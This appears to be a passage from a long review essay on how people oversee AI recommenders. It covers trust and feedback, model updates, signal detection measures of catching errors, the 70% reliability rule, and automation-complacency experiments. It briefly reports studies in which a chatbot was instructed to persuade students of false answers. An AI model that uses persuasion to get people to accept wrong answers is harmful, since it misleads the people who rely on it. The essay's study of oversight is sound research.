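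Trust also started high. In the first experiment, which gave feedback to all 123 students, an assistant that was right half the time persuaded students in 77% of disagreements on the first question and 54% on the fourth. For an assistant that was always right, the rate rose from 80% to 95%. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, the rate did not change systematically. These students had only five conversations each, with a chatbot instructed to persuade them of false answers. Four errors in a row are also a much clearer warning than a recommender's single failure in a hundred cases.

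Most experiments on AI advice don't give participants feedback on outcomes. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 74 studies and found only ten in which any participants learned the outcomes. The median study had 30 trials, in which a 90% reliable AI would make three errors on average. Without feedback, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.17 standard deviations. With feedback, they did better by 0.12, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI explained its advice, with people doing 0.31 worse without feedback and 0.30 better with it. None of the 74 studies varied feedback within a single experiment, so other differences between the studies may explain these results.

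People can find it harder to tell which advice was at fault when they learn the outcome late. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) had 26 people play a naval battle game with one AI adviser for defence and another for attack. Players decided once a minute how to divide their aircraft. The final score reflected all of these decisions but depended mainly on the timing of the defence, and the defence adviser tended to recommend sending aircraft too early and all at once. After a bad game, many players kept their defensive strategy and delayed their attacks instead, although the timing of attacks mattered less. The study had no comparison group with immediate outcomes, so it cannot show that the delay caused this mistake.

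In many jobs, operators never learn how some cases turned out. If an operator learns the truth in a random share q of cases, seeing k errors by a recommender with reliability r takes k/(q(1 − r)) cases on average. With one outcome in ten, seeing three errors by a 99% reliable recommender takes 3,000 cases. The missing outcomes are often not random. A bank finds out whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan, so an officer who follows bad advice to refuse a good customer never learns that the advice was wrong.

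An operator who sees outcomes only for accepted advice can learn from wrongly trusting the recommender on some kind of case, because a bad result will eventually follow. But if the operator wrongly distrusts it and keeps rejecting its advice, they never see that the advice was right, so the false overrides can continue indefinitely.

### What people infer from the errors they see

Even with feedback, an operator has to decide how much an error on one case should lower their trust in the recommender on others. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues studied this in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), where 203 people answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of either an AI or another person. Two-thirds then saw the true scores. Those who saw no scores expected another person to beat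 them by 0.8 questions per set and an AI to beat them by 3.0.

The researchers analysed the estimates with item response theory, a method from educational testing that explains a score by the difference between ability and difficulty. Here, ability means how capable each participant thought the AI was. A version with a separate ability for each topic fitted the estimates better than one with a single general ability, so people formed some picture of the AI's strengths and weaknesses. But they expected the AI's abilities to be much more closely correlated across topics than another person's, although the true correlations were similar.

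This expectation distorted what they learned. When a low-scoring AI did worse than expected, participants lowered their estimates by similar amounts in all four topics, including maths and video games, where they had already been underestimating it. The average estimates settled after four to six sets but never matched the true score for each topic. Participants saw only a total score for each set of 12 questions, so they could not have learned which individual questions the AI got wrong.

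Errors on one task can even discourage people from using an AI for a different task that they have seen it do well. In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, 2024), 611 people predicted how much water two invented crops would need, given the sunshine, temperature and wind. A hint made one crop fairly easy to predict, while the other was hard. Participants saw the AI's record on both crops over 20 example rounds and 10 practice rounds, then made ten predictions for each crop, choosing each time whether to use the AI's prediction instead.

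For the easy crop, the AI's predictions were as accurate as possible, with an average error of about 3 units compared with 8 or 9 for the participants. When the AI was equally good at the hard crop, participants delegated 46% of their easy predictions to it. When it made large errors on half of the hard predictions, they delegated only 35% of the easy ones. In another version, the AI made a moderate error on every hard prediction, and the share of easy predictions delegated fell by about the same amount, from 52% to 41%.

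Participants had direct evidence about the easy crop, so the AI's errors on the hard one gave them no good reason to change their minds. But general distrust does not fully explain the result, because errors on the easy crop sometimes made people more willing to delegate the hard one. In practice, an error on one task can justify caution on another if both depend on the same faulty data.

When errors occur also matters. Erlei and colleagues cite several studies in which people reacted more strongly to early errors than to later ones. Parakh and Feigh describe an experiment on cooking policies in which people who first saw the AI get something right relied on it more, and showed more automation bias, than people who first saw it fail. A highly reliable recommender will usually make a good first impression, since at 99% reliability there is a 74% chance that the first 30 cases contain no error.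 This may have some benefit, since Kelly and colleagues, in the trivia study, cite research in which people with a positive first impression predicted an AI's performance more accurately.

People also judge an AI by how obvious its errors are and how dangerous they could be. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) showed participants sequences of images in which a simulated AI had highlighted the people it detected near railway tracks. Participants rated the AI lower when it missed someone in plain view than when it missed someone small or partly hidden. Where the person stood relative to the tracks affected the ratings most, although Müller had told participants that the AI only had to detect people and could not assess danger. An operator who remembers errors this way may vividly remember a near miss on the tracks but have a poor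 idea of which people the AI tends to overlook.

### Language models that fail on easy tasks

These inferences are less dependable for general-purpose language models because the models' abilities are very uneven and they do too many kinds of task for anyone to sample them all. To be 95% confident that a model errs on less than 1% of questions in each of the 19 types in *Humanity's First Exam*, a user would need to see about 300 answers per type, or 5,700 in total, all of them correct.

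Users therefore have to extrapolate. Vafa and colleagues found that people do this in predictable ways. A developer could in principle use this finding to predict which questions are most likely to lead users to trust a model wrongly.

In the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, bids to use the AI were not significantly lower after easy failures than after hard ones, although failing at an easy task might be expected to be especially damaging to trust. The researchers had also predicted that the gap would widen as failures increased, but it did not.

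Two results suggest that easy failures mattered to some people. In an exploratory analysis, participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less after five easy failures than after five hard ones. Easy failures also lowered people's general expectations of how useful AI would be to them more than hard failures did, even though their bids hardly changed.

The design made the pattern of failures unusually easy to notice. The ten demonstration diagrams ran roughly from easiest to hardest or the reverse, and participants guessed before each one whether the AI would succeed. They then bid on eight new diagrams of varying difficulty. The main comparison uses the average bid, which can hide learning. Someone who had learned that the AI failed on simple diagrams could have bid low on those and high on the rest, and had the same average as someone who had learned nothing.

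A language model can also persuade people to accept its mistakes. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, 42% of students gave up their correct answer to the fifth question when they could discuss it with the assistant, compared with 17% when they saw only the hint. But students had some ability to tell when the assistant was wrong. In the first two experiments, before it had a track record, they deferred to it in 84% of disagreements when it was right and 57% when it was wrong, on questions where they had felt confident. On the questions they were least sure about, it was as persuasive when it was wrong as when it was right.

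### When an update moves the boundary

Updating a recommender can invalidate what its users have learned about when to trust it. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor who uses a 95% accurate system to predict which patients will return to hospital, and who has learned that it is dependable for elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, for whom the doctor still trusts it.

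The researchers borrow the term "backward compatible" from software engineering, where it describes an update that still works with older programs. They measure the compatibility of a new model h₂ with an old model h₁ as

C(h₁, h₂) = (cases that both models get right) / (cases that the old model gets right)

A score of 1 means that the update introduces no new errors, so it cannot harm an operator who trusts the AI only where the old version was right.

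They tested the idea in the assembly-line game. Workers played 150 rounds, and halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For some workers, the update was compatible. For example, Marvin might have gone from failing on all blue squares to failing only on small ones. For others, it introduced errors on objects that Marvin used to get right. Compatible updates improved the team's performance. Because they had to learn a new boundary, workers with the incompatible update did worse than workers whose Marvin stayed at 80%.

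In this game, a worker who does not adapt to an update can lose most of their earnings. Before the update, a worker who knows the boundary perfectly accepts the 80% of verdicts that are right and earns an average of 3.2 cents a round. Suppose that after the update all of Marvin's errors, now 15% of cases, fall on objects the worker trusts. A worker who does not adapt still accepts 80% of verdicts, but correct acceptances now make up only 65% of all cases and mistaken ones 15%. The average falls to 0.2 cents (0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16). Learning the new boundary perfectly would raise it to 3.4 cents, only 0.2 cents more than before the update. Each round played with the old mental model therefore loses 3 cents relative to the earlier average, and it would take 15 rounds with the new one to make up that loss.

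Ordinary training does not prevent this. Bansal and colleagues trained two types of simple model on data about reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, first with 200 examples and then with 5,000. The second version was always better at ranking cases by risk, but its compatibility with the first was only 0.40 to 0.76. Few real updates add so much data, so these scores may overstate the usual disruption.

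Developers can reduce the problem by adding a penalty to the training objective:

L + λD

L is the usual penalty for errors, D is an extra penalty for errors on cases that the old model got right, and λ sets how much D counts. In tests with one of the two model types, raising compatibility somewhat reduced accuracy only a little, but reaching a very high compatibility score could reduce it a lot.

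The compatibility score is less informative for highly reliable recommenders. Suppose the doctor's new 98% accurate system errs only on patients whom the old one got right. The score is still 93/95, or about 98%, because the new errors are few compared with the old system's correct answers. But a doctor who relied only on the old boundary would catch none of these errors, and would see an average of 50 patients before the first error suggested that the boundary had moved.

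## Measuring whether people catch the recommender's errors

The doctor with the updated system would catch none of its new errors, and a catch rate of zero would reveal the problem. Other catch rates are harder to interpret, because an operator can raise the rate by overriding more often. Someone who rejects 30% of all advice at random will catch about 30% of the errors but also reject about 30% of the good advice. Researchers therefore need both the catch rate and the false override rate to find out whether people can recognise errors.

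### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory combines the two rates. It describes how someone decides whether a signal is present when the evidence is unclear, as when a radar operator judges whether a faint blip is an aircraft. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI and have to detect inaccurate or unfair outputs. For an operator who receives advice, the signal is an error in the recommendation, so a caught error is a hit and a false override is a false alarm.

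Suppose each case gives the operator an amount x of evidence that the recommendation is wrong. When the recommendation is right, x varies around an average of 0. When it is wrong, x varies around a higher average, d'. Both distributions are bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and they overlap, so some right recommendations look worse than some wrong ones. Sensitivity is d', the distance between the two averages. The criterion is the value of x the operator requires before overriding the recommendation.

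Researchers can estimate both from an operator's decisions. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, a 2026 paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives the standard formulas:

d' = z(catch rate) − z(false override rate)

c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false override rate)]

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. The criterion c is zero for an operator who leans towards neither accepting nor overriding, and positive for one who needs strong evidence to override. In the persuasion experiments by Jones and colleagues, students who had felt confident rejected 43% of the wrong advice they disagreed with and 16% of the right advice. Treating them as a single operator gives a d' of about 0.8, which means they had some ability to spot errors, and a c of about 0.6, which means they leaned towards accepting the advice.

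Some researchers define the signal the other way round. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts following correct advice as a hit and following incorrect advice as a false alarm. This leaves d' unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so a positive c in that paper means a tendency to reject advice.

Sensitivity is hard to measure when errors are rare. A test of 300 cases with a 99% reliable recommender contains about three errors, so the catch rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, and z is infinite at 0% and 100%. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends adding half a case to each count and estimating sensitivity over several tests. This correction can mislead in a single test. Someone who accepted all 300 recommendations would catch no errors, but their corrected catch rate would be 12.5% (0.5/4) and their corrected false override rate would be 0.17% (0.5/298), which gives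 a d' of about 1.8.

### The best threshold for overriding

How much evidence an operator should demand depends on the recommender's reliability and on the cost of each mistake. Call accepting a wrong recommendation a missed error. Overriding is the better choice when its expected cost is lower:

P(right | evidence) × cost of a false override < P(wrong | evidence) × cost of a missed error

By Bayes' rule, the odds that the recommendation is wrong, given the evidence, are the odds before seeing the evidence, (1 − r)/r, times the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the recommendation were wrong than if it were right. The operator should therefore override when

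likelihood ratio > [r/(1 − r)] × [cost of a false override / cost of a missed error]

If wrongly accepting a recommendation is as harmful as wrongly overriding it, overriding a 60% reliable recommender is justified when the evidence is more than 1.5 times as likely when the recommendation is wrong as when it is right. For a 99% reliable recommender, the evidence has to be more than 99 times as likely.

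If β is this threshold and the evidence follows the two bell curves, the operator should override when x is above d'/2 + ln(β)/d'. The catch rate is then Φ(d'/2 − ln(β)/d') and the false override rate is Φ(−d'/2 − ln(β)/d'), where Φ(y) is the share of a standard bell curve below y. The table applies these formulas to an ideal operator with a d' of 1.5.

| Reliability | Cost of a missed error relative to a false override | Threshold β | Catch rate | False override rate | Missed errors per 1,000 cases | False overrides per 1,000 cases |
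|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Equal | 1.5 | 68% | 15% | 126 | 92 |
| 90% | Equal | 9 | 24% | 1.3% | 76 | 12 |
| 99% | Equal | 99 | 1% | 0.007% | 10 | 0.07 |
| 99% | 99 times | 1 | 77% | 23% | 2 | 224 |

If missing an error is as bad as overriding a correct recommendation, the ideal operator's catch rate falls from 68% to 1% as reliability rises from 60% to 99%, even though their eyesight, skill and effort stay the same. The number of uncaught errors still falls, from 126 to 10 per 1,000 cases, because the recommender makes far fewer errors. The operator also almost never overrides a correct recommendation at 99% reliability.

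This team would make more mistakes overall if the operator tried to keep the catch rate up. If the operator moved to the 99% recommender but kept the threshold they used with the 60% one, they would still catch 68% of errors and miss only about 3 per 1,000 cases. But they would also reject about 152 correct recommendations, while accepting every recommendation would lead to only 10 mistakes.

The last row of the table shows that the ideal operator's catch rate at 99% reliability returns to 77% if a missed error is 99 times as bad as a false override. But this operator also overrides 23% of the good advice, or about 29 false overrides for every error caught. That may be acceptable if an override means a second scan, but not if it means an operation. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly treat error detection as a less demanding goal for oversight than what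 they call synergy, which also requires people to avoid causing harm by intervening when the AI was right.

An operator who already has an opinion can use a related test to see whether their overrides improve on the AI alone. *Beyond AI advice* calculates team accuracy from the accuracy of the person and the AI and the rates at which the person follows right and wrong advice after disagreeing with it. Rearranging its formula shows that the team beats the AI when

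catch rate / false override rate > [(1 − p) × r] / [p × (1 − r)]

Here p is the person's own accuracy, r is the AI's, and both override rates include only cases where the two disagree. The formula assumes that the person's mistakes are independent of the AI's. A person who is right 70% of the time alone has to be 3.9 times as likely to override wrong advice as right advice if the AI is 90% reliable, and 42 times as likely if it is 99% reliable. The ratio for Jones's confident students was about 2.7.

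### What would show that an operator is at fault

A falling catch rate therefore does not prove that operators have become careless or that the team has become worse. Lower sensitivity is better evidence of a problem, because it means operators are worse at telling wrong advice from right at any given criterion. But the comparison has to use equally detectable errors, because a better recommender may have stopped making the obvious mistakes, leaving errors that are harder for anyone to see.

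Operators may also be complacent and check less than the potential harm warrants. Checking less lowers sensitivity, but sometimes it is the right choice. In the example where missed errors and false overrides are equally harmful, examining the evidence from a 90% reliable recommender's cases prevents about 12 wrong decisions per 1,000, after subtracting false overrides. At 99% reliability, the same work prevents only one wrong decision in about 28,000 cases, so skipping it would hardly be negligent. But if a missed error does 99 times as much harm as a false override, the same checks more than halve the total harm from mistakes, and skipping them would be a serious failure.

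A third fault is ignoring the stakes when setting the criterion. Researchers can test for it by changing the penalties while keeping the recommender and the cases the same.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out that people may perform equally well with two designs of AI support while using different thresholds for accepting evidence. This matters whenever one kind of mistake is worse than the other.

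### Experiments that vary reliability

Measures of sensitivity are useful here only if they measure sensitivity to the recommender's errors. Elder et al. (2022), in *Knowing When to Pass*, asked people to decide whether to bet on their team in a series of basketball games, with pay that depended on the results. Some had a highly reliable AI adviser, some had a less reliable one, and a control group had none. Participants with the more reliable AI made more accurate decisions and had higher sensitivity (d'). They also more often followed its advice not to bet, but its reliability had no effect on how often they followed advice to bet, or on their response bias.

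The signal in this study was that the team would win, so d' measured the quality of the bets, not the detection of AI errors. Someone who always copies an AI that is right about 70% of wins and 70% of losses has a betting d' of about 1.0. If the AI improves to 90% on both, the copier's d' rises to about 2.6, but the copier still catches none of its errors. Elder et al. found that participants undervalued the AI, so they were not simply copying it. Better advice improved the bets, but the results do not show whether people became better or worse at recognising bad advice.

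Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring the catch rate in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, an experiment in which 36 students in Taiwan judged whether a shape was nearer to a circle or an ellipse. Each student did 400 trials with an aid that was right 82% of the time, 400 with one that was right 50% of the time and 400 alone, with feedback after every trial. Students were significantly less accurate when the 82% aid was wrong than when it was right, but whether the 50% aid was right made no significant difference to their accuracy.

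An ideal operator would show the same pattern that Zhang and colleagues interpret as complacency. When there are only two answers, an aid that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss, so an ideal operator would ignore it. They would give some weight to an 82% reliable aid, which would make them more accurate when it is right and less accurate when it is wrong. On difficult shapes, students were about 2 percentage points more accurate overall with the reliable aid than with the unreliable one, despite catching fewer of its errors. On easy shapes, overall accuracy was almost the same with both aids.

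The true effect on the catch rate may have been larger, because Zhang and colleagues excluded four students who were right less than half the time when the reliable aid gave wrong suggestions on difficult shapes, on the grounds that they weren't engaging with the task. These students caught the fewest of the reliable aid's errors, so excluding them raised the average catch rate for that aid. In a second experiment, with 36 students, the researchers mixed trials with each aid and unaided trials at random. Wrong suggestions still lowered accuracy on difficult shapes, but the researchers found no sign that the effect depended on which aid had made them. They suggest that students could not easily keep track of each aid's reliability and instead judged each suggestion separately.

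People can also rely on an aid too little. McCarley (2020) gave people a detection task with an aid that stated its judgement and how certain it was. The aid's d' was 3, which corresponds to being right about 93% of the time if it has no bias toward either answer. Even so, people working with the aid performed close to the least efficient models McCarley compared them with, and much less efficiently than pairs of people working together. This seemed to be because they underused the aid, which would raise the catch rate and make the team look more careful.

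### How following and checking change with reliability

The largest synthesis of evidence on checking is in Schuler's (2024) University of Michigan dissertation, *Navigating Imperfect Automation*. It combined 22 studies in which people did one task with an automated aid and another by hand at the same time. The aid either raised an alarm or stayed silent, and in some studies people could check whether it was right. Schuler analysed alarms and silences separately because an aid can be good at one and poor at the other.

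When the share of alarms that were right rose by 10 percentage points, the share that people acted on without checking rose by about 7.4 points, and the share they checked fell by about 5.2. For the same increase in correct silences, unchecked acceptance rose by about 8.9 points and checking fell by about 9. Based on the fitted lines, people were more likely to follow the aid without checking than to check it when more than about 70% of alarms or about 60% of silences were right.

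Operators change their behaviour in the direction that an ideal operator would, and Schuler concludes that they check appropriately. But this change does not show that they check enough, because the analysis pools tasks that differ in workload and in the consequences of error. The evidence on checking also comes from only three publications for alarms and two for silences.

One experiment that Schuler describes appears to show that people react more strongly to missed problems than to false alarms. Gérard and Manzey (2010) used a simulated chemical plant and varied how often alarms and silences were correct. When the share of correct alarms fell from 90% to 70%, people followed about 25% fewer alarms without checking. A smaller drop in the share of correct silences, from 98% to 93%, produced a similar fall. Gérard and Manzey attributed the difference to people's desire to avoid missing a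 problem.

The formula for the best threshold suggests a simpler explanation. It depends on the odds r/(1 − r), which fall by a factor of nearly four in both cases, from 9 to 2.3 for the alarms and from 49 to 13 for the silences. A drop in r of 5 percentage points near the top of the scale can therefore justify as large a change in the criterion as a drop of 20 points lower down.

### The 70% rule

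According to a widely cited rule, an aid must be about 70% reliable to be worth using. The rule comes from Wickens and Dixon (2007), who compared how well people performed with imperfect diagnostic aids and without them. Across 35 data points, people performed better with more reliable aids, and reliability explained 41% of the variation. Below about 70% reliability, people tended to do worse with the aid than without it.

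The exact figure is uncertain. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) repeated the analysis more rigorously in *Separation Management* for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which wanted to know whether a tool that predicts aircraft conflicts was accurate enough to show to more controllers. Using 12 studies, they estimated the crossover at 65%, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 72%. They could not establish a similar cutoff for the share of alerts that were correct.

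They also found that the tool's reliability depended on which cases they counted. It was above the confidence interval when they included a large number of aircraft pairs that the tool had correctly ignored, and below it when they left out all such pairs. Testing a recommender on many cases where the right answer is obvious can therefore make it look more reliable.

The rule describes how people have behaved in experiments, not a property of aids. If consulting an aid takes no time or effort, it cannot harm an ideal operator, who would give a poor aid little weight and ignore a useless one. Real operators may do worse with a poor aid because it takes up their time or because they trust it too much. Wickens and Colcombe note in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* that people may keep depending on an aid below about 75% reliability even when they would do better to ignore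 it. The crossover should also vary with how well people can do the task alone, so advice that is right 80% of the time could help a novice but distract an expert.

Two aids with the same reliability can also affect people differently. In two experiments with student pilots, Wickens and Colcombe used collision alerts that were right 75% of the time. One version made equal numbers of misses and false alarms, while the other made four false alarms for every miss. Pilots complied less with the version that gave more false alarms, but with it they detected conflicts more accurately and did better at their simultaneous flying task. Reliability averages both kinds of error, and the operator has to respond to each differently.

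### Separating bad luck from bad judgement

A good decision to accept advice can still turn out badly. If an operator is 60% sure of their own answer and has good reason to think the AI is 95% likely to be right, they should accept its recommendation. If the recommendation proves wrong, the usual outcome-based definition counts accepting it as overreliance, although the operator would be right to do the same thing next time.

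Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that this definition leads to contradictory conclusions. Human-AI teams often do better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests people should rely on the AI more. Yet when researchers count the mistakes, they often find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests people should rely on it less.

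Guo and colleagues' alternative requires the person to make a first judgement alone. The reliance level is how often the person then chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own. Guo and colleagues compare this with the choices of a rational decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and chooses the one with the higher expected payoff. Overreliance means choosing the AI's answer more often than this decision-maker would, whatever the outcome of any single case.

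To illustrate the method, suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 cases with two possible answers. In 60 routine cases, the AI has a 90% chance of being right. In the other 40, which are unusual, the person has a 70% chance. The rational decision-maker follows the AI on the routine cases and the person on the unusual ones, and gets an average of 82 right. Someone who always followed the AI would average 66. The rational decision-maker still accepts about six wrong recommendations through bad luck.

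Now suppose that a real operator follows the AI in 80 of the 100 cases, chosen without regard to type, and gets 59.6 right on average. Someone who followed the AI equally often but chose the best cases for it would get 74. Guo and colleagues use that intermediate score to divide the operator's shortfall in two:

- *Reliance loss* is the cost of following the AI too often or too rarely. Here it is 82 − 74 = 8 cases.
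- *Discrimination loss* is the cost of following it in the wrong cases. Here it is 74 − 59.6 = 14.4 cases.

They then divide each loss by 16, the number of cases the rational decision-maker gains over whichever does better alone, the AI or the person, so that results from different tasks can be compared. The two losses roughly correspond to a poor criterion and poor sensitivity, and they need different remedies. Telling this operator to rely on the AI less might recover some of the 8 cases, but to recover the other 14.4, the operator would have to recognise which cases are unusual.

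Guo and colleagues applied the method to three well-known experiments and found sources of loss that the original researchers had not considered. The main practical difficulty is setting the benchmark, because researchers have to estimate how likely the person and the AI are to be right in each kind of case. This takes a lot of data when errors are rare. Asking for a first judgement may also make people more careful than they would be at work.

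### Why confidence is a poor substitute

Catch rates take a lot of effort to measure, and an easier option is to ask operators how sure they are that they checked the work properly. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested whether such reports are informative. They gave 36 people six short Python tasks with an AI coding agent. On two tasks the agent's code was correct, on two it visibly failed the supplied checks, and on two it passed the checks but had a hidden defect. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

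Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, at 4.30 against 4.12 in the first round of three tasks and 4.22 against 3.94 in the second. The agent's first attempt was right on only a third of the tasks, so rarity does not explain why people missed the defects.

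In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the compulsory checks, for example by running the code again or asking the agent to review it. But only 35 cases included a targeted test that could have revealed the defect. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it calculated a customer's balance. Running the supplied example again might not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In five of the 35 cases, participants produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise what it meant.

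Some participants may have had good reason not to look harder. One said that the tasks "felt low stakes" and that they would check a serious one more. That could justify a low catch rate, but not high confidence that the code met every requirement, since people who choose to skip checks should be less sure of the result.

Seeing their results after the first round helped participants catch more defects but did not make their confidence more accurate. The share of defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, partly because their tests were better targeted, while their average confidence on these tasks barely changed. A visible failure also seemed to make people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the true difference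 could easily be smaller.

Ratings of thoroughness were somewhat more informative than ratings of confidence. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on the task where they succeeded. But participants used the scale differently, so a high rating did not identify the more careful ones. Time was a clearer sign of success. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. A manager who inspected only solutions with confidence ratings of 3 or below would have found 9 of the 43 remaining defects and released the rest.

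## Whether rare errors are missed more often, and why

Even an ideal operator catches a smaller share of a recommender's errors as those errors become rarer. Real operators are at fault only if they miss more errors than an ideal operator would. Much of the evidence comes from aviation research, in which people monitor an automated system while doing other work by hand.

### The complacency experiments

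Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they considered the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. In two experiments, 40 people used a PC-based flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, described a 24-person experiment of the same design in more detail.

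Each person used a joystick to keep a target centred, transferred fuel between tanks to keep two of them at a set level, and supervised an automated system that monitored four gauges. In every 10-minute block, 16 malfunctions made a pointer drift away from the middle of its gauge. When the automation detected one, a red light came on and the computer fixed the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the drifting pointer and press a key.

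"Reliability" in these experiments means the share of malfunctions that the automation detected, not the share of all its outputs that were right. The automation detected 14 of 16 malfunctions (87.5%) in every block for some participants and 9 of 16 (56.25%) for others. For the rest, it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes.

People using automation with alternating reliability soon caught more than 80% of its failures, while the catch rate stayed low for people using automation with constant reliability. The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but they did in all eleven later ones. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off without warning. The constant group then caught more malfunctions than before, but still fewer than the alternating group.

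Rarity cannot explain this difference. Averaged over the two levels, the automation detected about 72% of malfunctions in both groups. Failures were also not rare for participants whose automation always missed 7 of 16 malfunctions, since they had one to catch about every 86 seconds. The researchers were surprised to find no significant difference between the two constant levels. But if they divided the 24 participants evenly, only six worked at each constant level, and those with the better automation had only two failures to catch per block. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that the level doesn't matter, though it is good evidence that constancy does.

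Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted the effect of constant reliability from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment". People form a fixed view of a device when they first use it, and each similar encounter reinforces that view. Automation whose reliability changes every ten minutes gives people less chance to form a fixed view.

Parasuraman and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when monitoring was the only task. People then detected failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied.

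### Nearly perfect automation

These results may not apply to the systems pilots supervise, because a cockpit system that missed one malfunction in eight would be unusable. Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, and Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, tested more realistic levels of reliability in two studies where people flew a simulated aircraft by hand and watched its displays for failures. These levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring. People also got worse at monitoring the highly reliable systems as they gained experience, especially when the displays were mentally demanding to check.

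The second study also tested whether people would notice a single automation failure over three sessions. This is closer to real work than two failures every ten minutes, but it provides much less information because each person either catches the one failure or misses it. The catch rate is therefore the share of people who noticed. One failure per person also cannot show whether those who missed it were less able to see it or had seen something odd but wanted more evidence.

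Bailey and Scerbo found that as reliability rose, people trusted the system more and monitored it less well. This does not show that the trust was excessive, because someone who has gone two sessions without a failure has good reason to trust the system more and check it less.

### Four explanations

Singh, Tiwari and Singh, who tested 120 non-pilots in a similar simulation, define complacency as the inability to detect an automation malfunction. That definition covers every missed failure, including those an ideal operator would miss. At least four processes could cause the misses, and each leads to a different prediction.

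| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Attention moves to other tasks | People miss more when they have other work, and do better at that work |
| Vigilance falls with time | People miss more late in a long watch, even with no other task |
| Rarity shifts the criterion | People miss more errors but also raise fewer false alarms, with the same sensitivity |
| People put in less effort | People spend less time checking as reliability rises, and check more if an error costs them more |

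More than one of these explanations may apply. A person who expects few errors may look away more often and also demand stronger evidence before acting.

### Attention to other tasks

The best evidence for the attention explanation is that people monitored well when they had nothing else to do. Another experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, which automated the same three tasks one at a time, also supports it. People detected more gauge malfunctions by hand when the computer took over one of the other tasks. The benefit faded with practice, perhaps because the tasks became easier to combine.

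People also paid limited attention to the task the computer was handling. The researchers had asked them to note occasional oddities in that task, such as a target that drifted slowly. Participants reported 50% of these oddities in tracking, 40% in gauge monitoring and 25% in fuel management.

Some of this inattention followed from the instructions. In the complacency experiment, the researchers told people to focus on the joystick tracking task and fuel management because the gauges would be automated. They also said that the automation was not completely reliable and that people had to catch whatever it missed.

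Pilots' incident reports suggest that the same thing happens outside the laboratory. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes Jones and Endsley's analysis of 143 incidents from 1986 to 1992 in which crews had lost track of their situation. The main problem was failure to monitor, most often because another task distracted the crew. Overreliance on automation was a separate, less common category. Because the reports cover only incidents, they don't show how often distracted pilots monitor successfully.

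If people had moved their attention to where it was more useful, their other work should have improved. The evidence that it did is weak. In the complacency experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference in tracking between people using automation with constant reliability and those using automation with alternating reliability, although the constant group missed far more failures. Gawron also describes a study by Prinzel and others in which 40 students did the same kinds of task. Those who scored high on a complacency questionnaire were worse at both monitoring the automation and tracking. They were also more prone to boredom, so they may have been less engaged with the whole session.

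This explanation applies less directly to radiologists, who have to look at every scan, although a long list of waiting scans may still distract them from the one on the screen.

### Vigilance and mind wandering

People get worse at detecting occasional events the longer they watch for them, a decline psychologists call the "vigilance decrement." It could particularly affect operators of highly reliable systems, because they may have to watch for hours before anything goes wrong.

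Fatigue does not explain the main complacency result. The alternating group quickly reached a high catch rate and kept it, although they watched for just as long as the constant group. In Bailey's work, people did get worse over time, but they were also gaining experience with the system, so they may have been learning to trust it rather than getting tired.

*Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2018) tested whether reliable automation makes people's minds wander. Sixteen volunteers from ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, supervised an autopilot that steered a drone around obstacles. Each did two sessions of about 50 minutes on separate days. The autopilot chose the wrong side in 40% of 67 encounters in the "Risky" session and in 7% in the "Safe" session. About every two minutes, volunteers saw a question on a second screen about what they had just been thinking.

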